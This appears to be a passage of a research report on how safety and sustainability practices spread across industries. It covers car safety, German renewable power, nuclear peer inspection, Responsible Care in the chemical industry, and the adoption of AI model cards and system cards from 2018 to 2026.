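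There was also no single solution to adopt. Enthusiasm shifted from battery cars to fuel cells and hybrids, then to biofuels and back to batteries. General Motors dismissed hybrids as a stopgap that fuel cells would soon make obsolete. DaimlerChrysler planned to sell 100,000 fuel-cell cars by 2006, and the industry kept postponing its target dates. A company that backed the wrong technology could lose a great deal, so the carmakers took out patents on all of them and went on improving the petrol engine. Penna and Geels conclude that an industry moves from the third phase to the fourth only when it converges on one dominant solution. In car safety the solution had been fairly clear, although carmakers and regulators argued for years over belts and airbags.

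Pressure also weakened as public attention peaked in 2007 and then shifted to the financial crisis. Carmakers that needed a federal rescue in 2009 began cooperating on emissions rules, but by 2012 they were lobbying against California again. Hybrid and electric cars had only about 3.5% of the American market in 2013. Electric car sales have grown a great deal since, so the study records a long delay rather than a final failure.

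### Which pressures moved the industry

Several pressures made cars safer, each in a different way. Crash research showed that design mattered, but for twenty years it led to little more than optional equipment and door latches. Carmakers installed seat belts under the threat of state rules, and federal law then required them. Wearing belts became common only after states made it compulsory. Insurers, who paid for injuries and could save money if cars became safer, successfully defended the airbag rule in court, and buyer demand then completed the adoption of airbags. Without outside pressure, carmakers offered safety features that were cheap and visible. One industry in one country cannot establish a general rule, but the low-carbon case supports the same conclusion, because political and market pressures stayed weaker there and the same companies hedged.

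Penna and Geels suggest using their model for problems such as obesity and food safety and for industries such as pharmaceuticals. They do not mention software, and AI differs from cars in ways that limit the comparison. Everybody could see road deaths rise in the early 1960s. Albaum calls deaths the only firm measure of highway injuries, then and now. Both sides could argue over the same death count, and people could later use it to judge whether a remedy worked. People who worry about AI have no such agreed count. They disagree about which harms matter most, and the gravest ones they fear have not happened.

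Cars also changed slowly. The airbag took 34 years to go from Hetrick's patent application to standard equipment in a Mercedes, and after fifteen years of legal dispute regulators were still arguing about the same device. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a test designed for one model may be out of date before a court could rule on it. The speed also has an advantage, because a developer can start publishing a document or running a test without rebuilding a factory.

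The largest difference between car safety and AI safety may be who benefits. An airbag protects the person who buys the car, so consumer demand could eventually drive adoption in place of regulation. Some AI safety measures also protect the customer, such as those that stop a system from leaking a customer's data. But much of the benefit of AI safety goes to people who are not customers. The same is true of low-carbon cars, and in 2012 the market for those still needed stronger policy.

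## Renewable power in Germany and peer inspection in nuclear power, 1979–2022

A household that switches from coal power to wind power gets the same electricity as before, and most of the benefit goes to other people. Germany still raised the renewable share of its electricity from 3.6% in 1990 to 44.6% in 2022, largely by guaranteeing a price to anyone who generated renewable power. American nuclear utilities had a stake in each other's safety, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. They agreed to let each other's staff inspect their plants. American chemical companies faced a similar threat but adopted a voluntary code without outside inspection, which worked much less well.

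### Wind and solar power before 1990

The German niche for wind and solar power grew out of the oil crises of the 1970s. The government responded mainly by supporting coal and nuclear power, according to *The politics and policy of energy system transformation* (Jacobsson and Lauber, 2006), but it also raised annual research spending on renewables from about DM 20 million in 1974 to a peak of DM 300 million in 1982. Between 1977 and 1989 it funded about 40 projects on small and medium-sized wind turbines, as well as work on solar cells at 18 universities, 39 firms and 12 research institutes. The wind programme had enough money to fund most of the projects that applied. One very large turbine, GROWIAN, allegedly served to show that wind power was not viable.

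Little of this work reached the grid, and at the end of 1989 Germany had only 20 megawatts of wind power. Utilities already had a legal duty to buy renewable electricity in their areas, at a price equal to what they saved by not generating it themselves. The duty had little effect because the large utilities could decide how to calculate those savings, and they counted only fuel.

The Chernobyl accident in 1986 turned many Germans against nuclear power. They had been about evenly divided for ten years, but within two years of the accident, more than 70% opposed nuclear power and barely 10% supported it. Also in 1986, the German Physical Society warned of a climate catastrophe, and in March 1987 Chancellor Helmut Kohl called climate the most important environmental problem. Farmers and anti-nuclear activists put up some wind turbines to show that there was an alternative. However, the accident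 did not make wind power cheaper, and falling oil prices widened the cost gap between wind and conventional power.

### The law of 1990

A parliamentary commission on climate proposed several measures, including a law on feeding renewable electricity into the grid. *Three decades of renewable electricity policy in Germany* (2022) describes a growing consensus in all parties that it was time to create markets for renewable energy technologies. The Ministry of Economic Affairs objected to subsidising technologies that could not compete, but it did not persuade every member of the governing coalition.

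The Feed-in Law of 1990 required utilities to connect renewable generators to the grid and buy their electricity. For wind and solar power, utilities had to pay 90% of the average price that final customers paid, or about DM 0.17 per kilowatt-hour. A farmer with a turbine did not have to negotiate a contract, enter a bidding procedure or obtain complicated permits.

Geels writes in *The Multi-level Perspective on Sustainability Transitions* that the proposal succeeded "by accident", because German reunification preoccupied the government. The large utilities were also busy taking over East Germany's electricity sector, and they saw little to fear in a law meant mainly for a few hundred megawatts of small hydropower. As late as 1994, Angela Merkel, then the environment minister, thought renewables were unlikely ever to supply more than 4% of German electricity.

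Luck better explains why the law met weak resistance than why it was proposed and passed. Jacobsson and Lauber show that several associations had already worked out the basic idea and that every party voted for the law. One of these associations represented about 3,500 owners of small hydropower plants, many of them conservatives who could campaign for the law among other small businesses.

Wind capacity grew from about 20 megawatts in 1989 to nearly 490 in 1995, with further help from federal and state subsidies. The guaranteed price was still far too low for solar power. The solar industry survived the 1990s on a federal programme for about 2,200 roofs, on cities that had their utilities pay the full cost of solar electricity, and on several thousand orders that Greenpeace collected.

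### The defeat of 1997 and the act of 2000

Once the law began to have an effect, the large utilities challenged it in court and complained to the European Commission. In 1997 the government proposed to cut the payments. Metalworkers, farmers and church groups joined environmental and renewable-energy associations in a mass demonstration, with support from the machinery makers' association. A Christian Democrat who was also a wind-industry executive remarked, "In this matter we collaborate with both the Greens and the Communists". The proposal lost in committee by eight votes to seven. Even if it had passed there, it might have failed in the full chamber, where as many as 20 members of Kohl's party group seem to have been ready to vote against it.

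The law had helped to create the coalition that saved it. After seven years of sales, turbine makers, their suppliers and turbine owners had an economic reason to defend it, in addition to the environmental one. Jacobsson and Lauber see this feedback as the key to the whole German case: a small market attracts firms, which strengthen the lobby, which obtains rules that enlarge the market.

Social Democrats and Greens formed a government after the 1998 election. The economics minister resisted their plans for renewables, so members of parliament introduced a bill themselves. The resulting Renewable Energy Sources Act of March 2000 guaranteed payments for renewable power for 20 years, with separate rates for each technology. A solar installation on a building received about €0.51 per kilowatt-hour, more than five times the starting rate for wind. The rate for new solar installations fell by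 about 5% a year, but each owner kept the rate in force when the installation started up. The act also spread the cost evenly across the country. One large utility, which had paid more than its share, supported that provision, so the big utilities were no longer united against the bill.

The renewable share of Germany's electricity rose from 6.6% in 2000 to 15.9% in 2009. Households, farmers, municipal utilities and project developers built most of the new renewable capacity. The incumbent utilities produced only 6.5% of renewable electricity in 2010 and had been investing in new coal and gas plants.

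### Fukushima and the return of the large firms

In 2009 a new government decided to reverse the earlier plan to close Germany's nuclear plants. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, it restored the phase-out, with 2022 as the target date, and adopted a goal of 80% renewable electricity by 2050. German wind and solar power had been mostly research projects at the time of Chernobyl, but by the time of Fukushima they had an established payment scheme and their prices were falling fast. From 2010 to 2020 the average worldwide cost of electricity fell by 85% for large solar plants, 56% for onshore wind and 48% for offshore wind.

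The transition also caused problems. The surcharge that paid for renewables rose from 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2009 to 6.24 cents in 2014, and German households' electricity prices became the highest in Europe. Cheaper Chinese panels drove many German manufacturers into bankruptcy. Wind and solar plants, which cost very little to run, took market share from the big utilities' coal and gas plants and lowered wholesale prices. E.ON, one of the four largest utilities, split in two in 2014.

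Officials considered the utilities too big to fail and slowed the expansion of renewable power. They cut the guaranteed payments in several rounds. Hoppmann and colleagues (2014), in *Compulsive Policy Making*, found that policymakers had repeatedly changed the solar payments, often to fix particular problems as they came up. From 2017, officials replaced the guaranteed payments with auctions, which suited companies with the staff and capital to prepare bids. They also promoted offshore wind farms, whose size and cost suited large firms. The utilities, which had fought renewable power, thus gained a larger role in it.

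For advocates of renewable power, Chernobyl, reunification and Fukushima were luck. The speed at which solar panels became cheaper after 2006, which nobody had foreseen, was also luck to some extent. Campaigners could influence whether they had a proposal, working machines and enough allies when an opportunity came. The narrow committee vote in 1997 was partly luck and partly something they could influence.

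### Peer inspection after Three Mile Island

In 1979 an accident damaged the fuel in a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. In response, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. INPO is a non-profit body that sets safety standards and inspects its members' plants. Every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it ever since. INPO describes its methods in part of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

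Inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) visit each plant about every two years. They alternate between a full review, which meets the rules of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, and a smaller visit. A full review team has traditionally had 18 to 25 people, including staff from other utilities. They compare the plant with written objectives that often go beyond the legal minimum, in areas such as maintenance, chemistry and fire protection, and watch operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO gives each plant a score from 1 to 5, and the inspectors present their findings to the utility's chief executive in person. They often add impressions they cannot yet document, so the utility can deal with a problem before it affects performance.

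Between visits, INPO's staff study operating data from every plant for signs of decline. Members also report mishaps, the most urgent within six working days, and INPO circulates the lessons. It makes some of the resulting recommendations compulsory, and the next inspection team checks whether each plant has carried them out.

If a plant does not improve, INPO's chief executive raises the matter with the utility's chief executive and then, if necessary, with its board. INPO can also suspend a member. The utilities have authorised INPO to send its reports to their collective insurer, and the results affect their premiums. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) describes INPO's standards as a key reference for insurers deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what premium.

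The reports are confidential, because INPO believes that plant staff would otherwise not speak frankly. The public cannot use them to judge a plant, but the regulator has some access. When INPO learns of a violation of federal rules, it tells the utility to report it, and if the utility does not, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO had twice given the NRC its own assessment of a plant. The NRC then did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. The paper cites Joseph Rees, who studied INPO and judged it highly successful, for the description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Cooperation was also easier because the industry had few companies and regulation reduced competition between them.

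INPO reports that the median plant now runs at more than 93% of its capability and that radiation doses and industrial accidents are near record lows. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to INPO, because every utility joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC regulated the same plants throughout. Good operation also saves money. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. A nuclear utility therefore bears a large share of the harm that an inspection prevents.

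The arrangement is under some strain. By April 2026, only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, though others were considering it. Most of these newcomers have never built a reactor and have not seen how inspection improves reliability. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, called INPO's process far more intrusive than the NRC's own and cited the industry's strong safety culture as a reason to reduce federal inspections. If utilities obey INPO partly because they fear the NRC, fewer federal inspections could weaken INPO's inspections too.

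### Lessons for AI from nuclear power and aviation

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw on nuclear power and aviation to advise the AI industry. They argue that voluntary initiatives can use the expertise and resources of frontier developers without overburdening them. They draw four lessons from each industry and use them to make five recommendations for consortia such as the Frontier Model Forum and two for national regulators.

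Aviation is a useful addition because airlines compete for passengers, and competition is one of the main obstacles to safety practices in AI. Simpson and colleagues use incident statistics and case histories to assess industry consortia in aviation and nuclear power, and consider them key to improving safety in both. But both industries also have powerful government regulators. And because the consortia are thought to have worked in both, these cases can show how a voluntary scheme operates but not how often such schemes fail.

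### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry also had a disaster that damaged every company's reputation. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In a chapter on trade associations' environmental codes, Jennifer Nash observes that such codes have appeared only in industries that citizens and government distrusted or considered inherently unsafe.

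The Chemical Manufacturers Association started Responsible Care in October 1989 and required all its members to adopt it. The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox point out that the codes specified activities and left the results to each company. For example, a member had to keep reducing its waste but could comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress and did not need outside verification. The association, whose approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled a member for falling short.

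King and Lenox tested the programme using the emissions that American factories must report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities of about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical's danger by the size of spill that requires emergency action, so a pound of a chemical with a one-pound limit counted as much as 5,000 pounds of one with a 5,000-pound limit. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, measured how far each facility was above or below that level, and compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

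Members improved no faster than non-members, and in the simpler statistical models they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. But this second test relied on little data, because it could detect an effect only from firms that joined or left during the period. The safest conclusion is that the programme had no visible benefit for members' emissions, and that the evidence that it made them worse is weak.

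The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Improvement accelerated after 1990, but mainly among non-members, possibly because the programme drew public attention to the companies outside it. The comparison has limits, since members may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, and the study did not measure accidents or emergency planning.

The firms that joined tended to be large and well known, and they polluted more than others of their size and type. King and Lenox describe two dangers in a scheme without penalties. Poor performers may join to hide among better ones (adverse selection), and members may do less than they promised because nobody is checking (moral hazard). The programme also protected a shared reputation, which an association can do by improving public perceptions while pollution stays the same. AI companies that adopt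 a common code after a scandal would have the same temptation.

An industry representative responded to the research in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. We cannot tell from the 1996 data whether the reformed programme worked better.

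### Fast changes and deep changes

Responsible Care was easy for companies to accept because it left most decisions to them. Changes in energy, transport and food involve a similar trade-off between speed and depth. Solar panels, for example, have spread faster than car sharing or whole-house renovation. Geels explains that modular changes, which replace one part of a system, cause less disruption and suit the interests of existing firms, ordinary consumers and policymakers.

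But a modular change can later force deeper ones. Solar panels and wind turbines fed into the existing German grid, but their output varied with the weather, so the system increasingly needed storage and more flexible demand. Geels suggests that researchers study when such knock-on effects occur instead of repeating calls for deeper change.

Peer inspection in nuclear power is an exception to the pattern. It gave outsiders access to plants, staff and chief executives, yet the whole industry accepted it, partly because utilities had just seen how an accident at one of them could harm the others. A deep change can spread quickly, but the nuclear case suggests that it needs unusually strong pressure to do so.

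### Six conditions for diffusion

The cases in this section and the history of car safety suggest six conditions that help a practice spread. No published study proposes this list, and each condition has at least one counterexample.

| Condition | Cases that support it | Cases that cut against it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable benefit: outsiders can see whether the practice works | Crash deaths helped to make the case for safer cars. Nuclear utilities could count shutdowns. | Swedish crash data showed that belts worked, but most drivers still did not wear them. |
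| Secure early support: money or protection lasts until the practice is ready | German research grants and guaranteed payments kept wind and solar power going. | INPO had no long period of development before the whole industry joined. |
| Broad coalition: groups with different interests defend the practice | Unions, farmers, churches and manufacturers saved the German payments in 1997. | A few doctors, senators and one lawyer did most of the work behind the 1966 car safety act. |
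| A shock that finds a solution ready | Fukushima came when renewable power was established. The General Motors scandal came after a decade of crash research. | Three Mile Island came before INPO existed, and the utilities created it within the year. |
| Rules that bind all competitors | Federal car standards and the German Feed-in Law applied to every company. | Congress banned the seat belt interlock after a year. German utilities sidestepped their earlier duty to buy renewable power. |
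| Private sanctions: insurers, customers or peers penalise poor practice | INPO's findings affect insurance rates. Responsible Care lacked penalties and showed no benefit. | Renewable power spread in Germany through public law, without private penalties. |

Rules and private sanctions seem to matter most for whether companies carry out a practice properly. Responsible Care reached every member of its association without either, but it did not measurably change their emissions. None of these cases shows private sanctions succeeding without the law behind them. The nuclear insurer acts alongside a federal regulator, and State Farm could defend the airbag rule only because the 1966 act gave it grounds to sue.

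The list relies on hindsight, which critics also see as a weakness of transition studies generally. It comes from a handful of well-documented cases, so the same cases cannot also test it, and they are too few to show how much each condition contributes. A fair test requires practices that were not used to create the list, including some that failed.

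## Model cards and the documentation of AI models, 2018–2026

Model cards have a known origin, a published template and eight years of records, which makes them a good first case from AI. Nine researchers, eight of them at Google, proposed them in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), in response to failures that were discovered only after companies had deployed their models. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems did not detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that computer vision systems made disproportionately many errors on some groups, such as darker-skinned women. Buyers could not have learned this from the documentation, which, if it existed at all, gave little information about how well a model worked.

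Mitchell and colleagues compared the problem to crash testing. Test dummies with typical female characteristics came into use only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts.

### A card for a smile detector

The proposed card was a one- or two-page record with nine sections. "Model details" gives the developer, the version and the type of model. "Intended use" lists the uses the developers intended and those they advise against. "Factors" lists what could affect the model's performance, such as the age of the people in a photograph, the camera or the lighting. "Metrics" covers which errors the developers measured and why. Two sections describe the evaluation data and the training data, and "quantitative analyses" gives the results. "Ethical considerations" covers sensitive data and possible harms, and "caveats and recommendations"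 covers anything left over, such as groups missing from the test data.

The results are the most important part of a model card, because Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report them separately for each group of people. An average can hide a high error rate in a small group. If a classifier is wrong about 5% of 900 younger people and 30% of 100 older men, its overall error rate is only 7.5%. They also wanted developers to report results for combinations of characteristics, such as race and sex. In a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors, the court reasoned that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people as factory workers. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men, so Black women got neither kind of job.

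The paper's main worked example is a card for a model that detects smiles, tested on public photographs of celebrities. The card breaks down four error rates by age and gender. Two of these are the false negative rate, which is the share of smiles the model missed, and the false discovery rate, which is the share of people marked as smiling who were not. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, while older men had a much higher false discovery rate than other groups, so a single number would not have been enough. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the model might suit an application that looks for fun moments in a photo collection, but perhaps not one with a diverse audience. The photographs had no labels for race or skin type, so the card could not cover the kind of failure that had prompted the proposal.

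A second card compared the first and fifth versions of a classifier for toxic comments. The first performed badly on several terms, including "gay" and "lesbian", which some users had already noticed. The fifth did much better. The comparison supported writing a new card with each release.

The datasheet for datasets, a companion to the model card, documents the data that goes into a model rather than the model that results. Timnit Gebru, who also co-wrote the model card paper, developed it with other colleagues. They borrowed the idea from the electronics industry, where manufacturers supply a sheet describing how each component performs under test. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) describes datasheets as recording a dataset's characteristics and purpose, and how its makers collected and processed the data.

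Mitchell and colleagues made the card easy for companies to accept. Developers could adapt the sections to their own case and did not have to reveal proprietary data or training techniques. In the terms of transition studies, this approach was fit-and-conform from the start. The researchers also foresaw the risk of hollow adoption. They warned that a card's value depended on its writer's integrity, and they thought it unlikely that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones. They also recommended outside audits and adversarial testing.

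### Hugging Face and the empty fields

Model cards spread beyond research largely through Hugging Face, a website where developers share trained models. The company published guidelines for writing cards, gave each model a page that displays its card, and later offered a form for people who do not write code. Developers could then create a card where they uploaded the model, with little extra work.

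Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined all 74,970 models on the site as of October 1, 2022. They found cards for 32,111 of them, or 42.8% (the paper also gives 44.2%, which does not match its counts). Although most models had no card, those that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

Many cards contained little information. Liang and colleagues searched the cards for keywords belonging to each section, which can detect whether a section exists but not how good it is.

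| Section of the card | Share of all 32,111 cards | Share of the 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers filled in what they already knew, such as training settings, but describing a model's limitations takes further testing and thought. Hugging Face's user research found that the sections on limitations and uses were the hardest to write. The share of cards with a training section rose over time, while the shares with limitations and evaluation sections fell. When developers did report an evaluation, they tended to give one overall result instead of the breakdown by group that was the point of the original proposal.

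Environmental impact was the only other section that became more common, and tools that build models automatically wrote 542 of the 639 environmental sections. Templates and software can evidently reduce the work of documentation, but only for facts that a program can record by itself.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a later study of 100 cards on the same site, found model architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements in more than 90% of them. More than 80% had nothing on interpretability (how the model arrives at its outputs). The sample is small and the method differs from the earlier study's, so the two do not establish a trend. In both, however, technical description was far more common than information relevant to safety.

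Liang and colleagues also tested whether a card benefits its author. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one. Each took about 40 minutes. The team compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models left unchanged. In the first batch of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% for the unchanged models, so the cards had no visible effect. In the second batch of 16, downloads rose by 29%, with a plausible range of about 11% to 48%.

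The paper suggests that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is unconvincing because the researchers added the second batch only a week later, and its three weeks also included Thanksgiving. The samples are small, and although a good card may attract users, nobody has shown that it reliably does. This uncertain benefit may help explain why so many developers skipped a task that takes 40 minutes.

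### From two pages to 30,000 words

Frontier developers turned the card into a much longer document. OpenAI published a system card, a report on safety and capabilities, with GPT-4 in March 2023. That July, Google and other leading companies pledged at the White House to publish reports on major new models more powerful than any before them. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) says the reports were to include tests for dangerous capabilities, important performance limits, effects on fairness and bias, and adversarial testing results.

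In the collection assembled by Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, system cards averaged about 30,700 words by September 2026, nearly 60 times the average for the 100 most downloaded cards on Hugging Face in 2022. Campsie and colleagues found the system cards hard to compare because some developers report dozens of quantitative tests and others a handful, and two companies may use the same benchmark with different versions, tools or settings. Mitchell and colleagues had hoped that buyers would compare models by their cards, but system cards have no common template to make this possible. Unlike the short card, the system card has not reached a dominant design in the phases that Geels describes.

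The content of model cards changed too. The makers of a smile detector can list the groups it might fail because it has only one task. General-purpose models have countless uses and users, and their developers have concentrated on overall capability and severe dangers. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), for example, covers malicious use, loss of control, and the model's abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks, which test for qualities such as fairness and privacy. The incumbents kept the document and the testing but largely dropped the breakdown by group, which looks like what Smith called translation. They had a good reason for the change, since the cards written in 2018 did not cover models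 that might help someone build a weapon.

The original model card format still works for models with a single task. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, along with a model card that included evaluation details. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), including Margaret Mitchell, who led the 2018 proposal, welcomed it in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* as the first model card in a field where platforms had relied on a few opaque classifiers. They wrote that the makers of the other classifiers had been reluctant to go first, although outsiders had asked for evidence that the products worked. Eight years after the proposal, model cards were still not used in every part of the industry.

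### Late, thin and missing cards

In 2025 several frontier developers released models before publishing their documentation, or without publishing it at all. OpenAI published the system card for Deep Research weeks after the launch. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a card, while advertising that the model led common benchmarks by "meaningful margins". A Google spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the company had tested the model before release and that a report on it was "forthcoming".

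Google's six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) followed on April 16. It set out the company's policy of publishing one detailed technical report per family of models, after the models became generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities from time to time. Google was calling Gemini 2.5 Pro a preview, although the public could already use it. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Fortune that Google either had not finished its safety tests or had decided to withhold the results until the full release. Google's stated policy fits the second explanation better, but outsiders could not rule out the first.

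In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking a promise it had made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. They asked the company to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, to publish safety reports on a fixed schedule, and to name the outside bodies that had tested each model. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports Google's reply that it was keeping its commitments and that testers including the UK AI Security Institute had examined Gemini 2.5. A longer report on the model had appeared in late June.

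OpenAI gave a different reason for not publishing a safety report on GPT-4.1, saying that it was "not a frontier model". Its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. The White House pledge gives this argument some support, since it covered only models beyond the state of the art. The same wording counts against Google, which was presenting Gemini 2.5 Pro as the leading model. Both companies relied on how they defined a word, "frontier" for OpenAI and "release" for Google, and a voluntary pledge leaves those definitions to the company.

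Meta published a card for Llama 4, but safety researchers criticised it as short and lacking in detail. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) described such cards as an industry standard. Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* quotes a researcher named Marks, who conceded that Google and OpenAI had problems of their own but argued that they at least tested their models and recorded the findings. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that it was false to claim the company had done no tests for dangerous capabilities, but without a card readers could not settle the dispute.

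xAI's record in 2026 was uneven. It published the card for Grok 4.20 in April, but launched Grok 4.5 in July without one, according to Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, a trade-press article. Campsie and colleagues describe Grok 4.6, from August, as the first Grok model with extensive documentation.

These delays are easier to understand if documentation now takes more work. A short card that takes forty minutes to write doesn't delay a launch. A system card depends on weeks of tests, so a company that insists on publishing it on the first day may have to hold back a finished model while competitors release theirs. The burden of documentation, c in the earlier formula, is low only for short cards, so the expectation that documentation should spread easily applies much less to system cards.

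### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023, provides the best series of figures on what companies disclose. Its 100 points cover the resources used to build a company's flagship model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model itself, and its distribution and use. Companies can earn points with a good model card, but also by publishing the information elsewhere.

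| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Source of information | Public documents | Reports by the companies | Reports by 7 companies, public documents for 6 |
| Criteria | Original 100 | Same 100 | Revised 100 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

The average scores rose sharply and then fell sharply, but they are not directly comparable because the three editions measured different things. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies for reports, and the companies disclosed new information on 16.6 of the 100 points on average. The public gained information, but partly because the researchers had asked for it. In 2025 only 30% of the companies approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency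 Index* (2025) reports that the researchers had also made several criteria stricter, so that a disclosure had to be useful to count.

The mix of companies matters as much. Four companies entered the index in 2025 with low scores: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). The overall average was 40.69, so the nine companies that had also taken part in 2024 averaged about 49. Roughly half of the apparent fall from 58 therefore comes from adding these four. The rest reflects some mix of real decline, stricter criteria and the departure of five companies scored in 2024.

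Individual companies' scores are a safer guide, though the stricter criteria affect them too. Meta's score fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025, and Mistral's fell from 55 to 18. Mistral submitted its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher, so some of its fall may reflect less cooperation. Meta submitted a report in both years, so its fall is harder to attribute to this. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025.

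Long system cards have not solved this problem. Anthropic's are the longest on average in Campsie and colleagues' collection, yet the company ranked in the middle of the index. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, received no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture, although Mitchell and colleagues had put the type of model in the first section of the card.

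Datasheets have been less successful than model cards, since training data remains among the least documented subjects. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable models that anyone can download and found that none included the full account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Datasheets and model cards came from overlapping groups of researchers at about the same time and use similar forms. Datasheets have probably done worse because a list of data sources can help competitors and copyright lawyers, whereas a table of test results is mostly good publicity for the model.

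Some companies may disclose more because of their customers. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, which have their own risks to manage and can ask questions before they sign a contract. Amazon, the fourth company in this group, scored much lower, so having business customers does not guarantee a high score.

Searches in early December 2026 found no new edition of the index. The nearest substitute is *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for models that German public bodies might use. *MÖVE* scored the documentation of 39 models from 13 providers on 21 questions based on the EU's AI Act, and the average score was 64%. Apertus 70B, a Swiss model designed with that law in mind, scored highest at 90.5%. The questions and models differ from those of the index, so the higher average does not mean that disclosure recovered in 2026.

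### Why documentation stays shallow

Research on the people who write these documents helps explain the empty fields. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people working on responsible AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. Many of the studies up to 2022 found that companies kept no such documentation, because managers did not see its importance and staff had no incentive to write it. More recent studies describe standard documentation procedures run by specialists, and greater use of model cards, datasheets and system cards. Some companies now consider the quality of documentation in performance reviews.

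The remaining obstacles are mostly organisational. Teams in the same company follow different standards, and it is often unclear who is responsible for a document. Models change so quickly that their documentation falls out of date. Some practitioners worry that documentation is becoming a compliance exercise that no longer prompts anyone to think about the model. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies prioritise developing and releasing products over responsible AI work.

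A similar number report a lack of expertise, which affects the most demanding parts of a card. For example, a developer has to choose among several definitions of fairness before reporting results by group, and the choice depends on how people will use the model. One study found that many practitioners ran every fairness measure in their software without understanding them, then used the results to justify the model. A card written this way would have a full evaluation section and still mislead its readers. Most studies of model cards would miss this problem because they count filled sections.

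Fairness is harder to assess in generative models, because staff struggle to define a fair output when a model can produce almost anything and may affect almost anyone. This is another reason the breakdown by group has not carried over to system cards.

The review relies mainly on interviews, in which people describe their own work and may make it sound better than it is. Only nine of the studies included participants from Asia, so the review provides little evidence about Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they know the subject well but also have a stake in it. But the studies found similar obstacles across six years and many companies, and employees have little reason to invent complaints about their employers' priorities.

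### Model cards and the four tests

Model cards come closest to being an industry-wide norm in the number of developers that use them. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index that Campsie and colleagues built from published documentation, covers 28 models from nine developers, including Moonshot and DeepSeek in China. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a standing list, includes small and specialised models. Frontier developers now so rarely release a major model without any documentation that doing so makes news.

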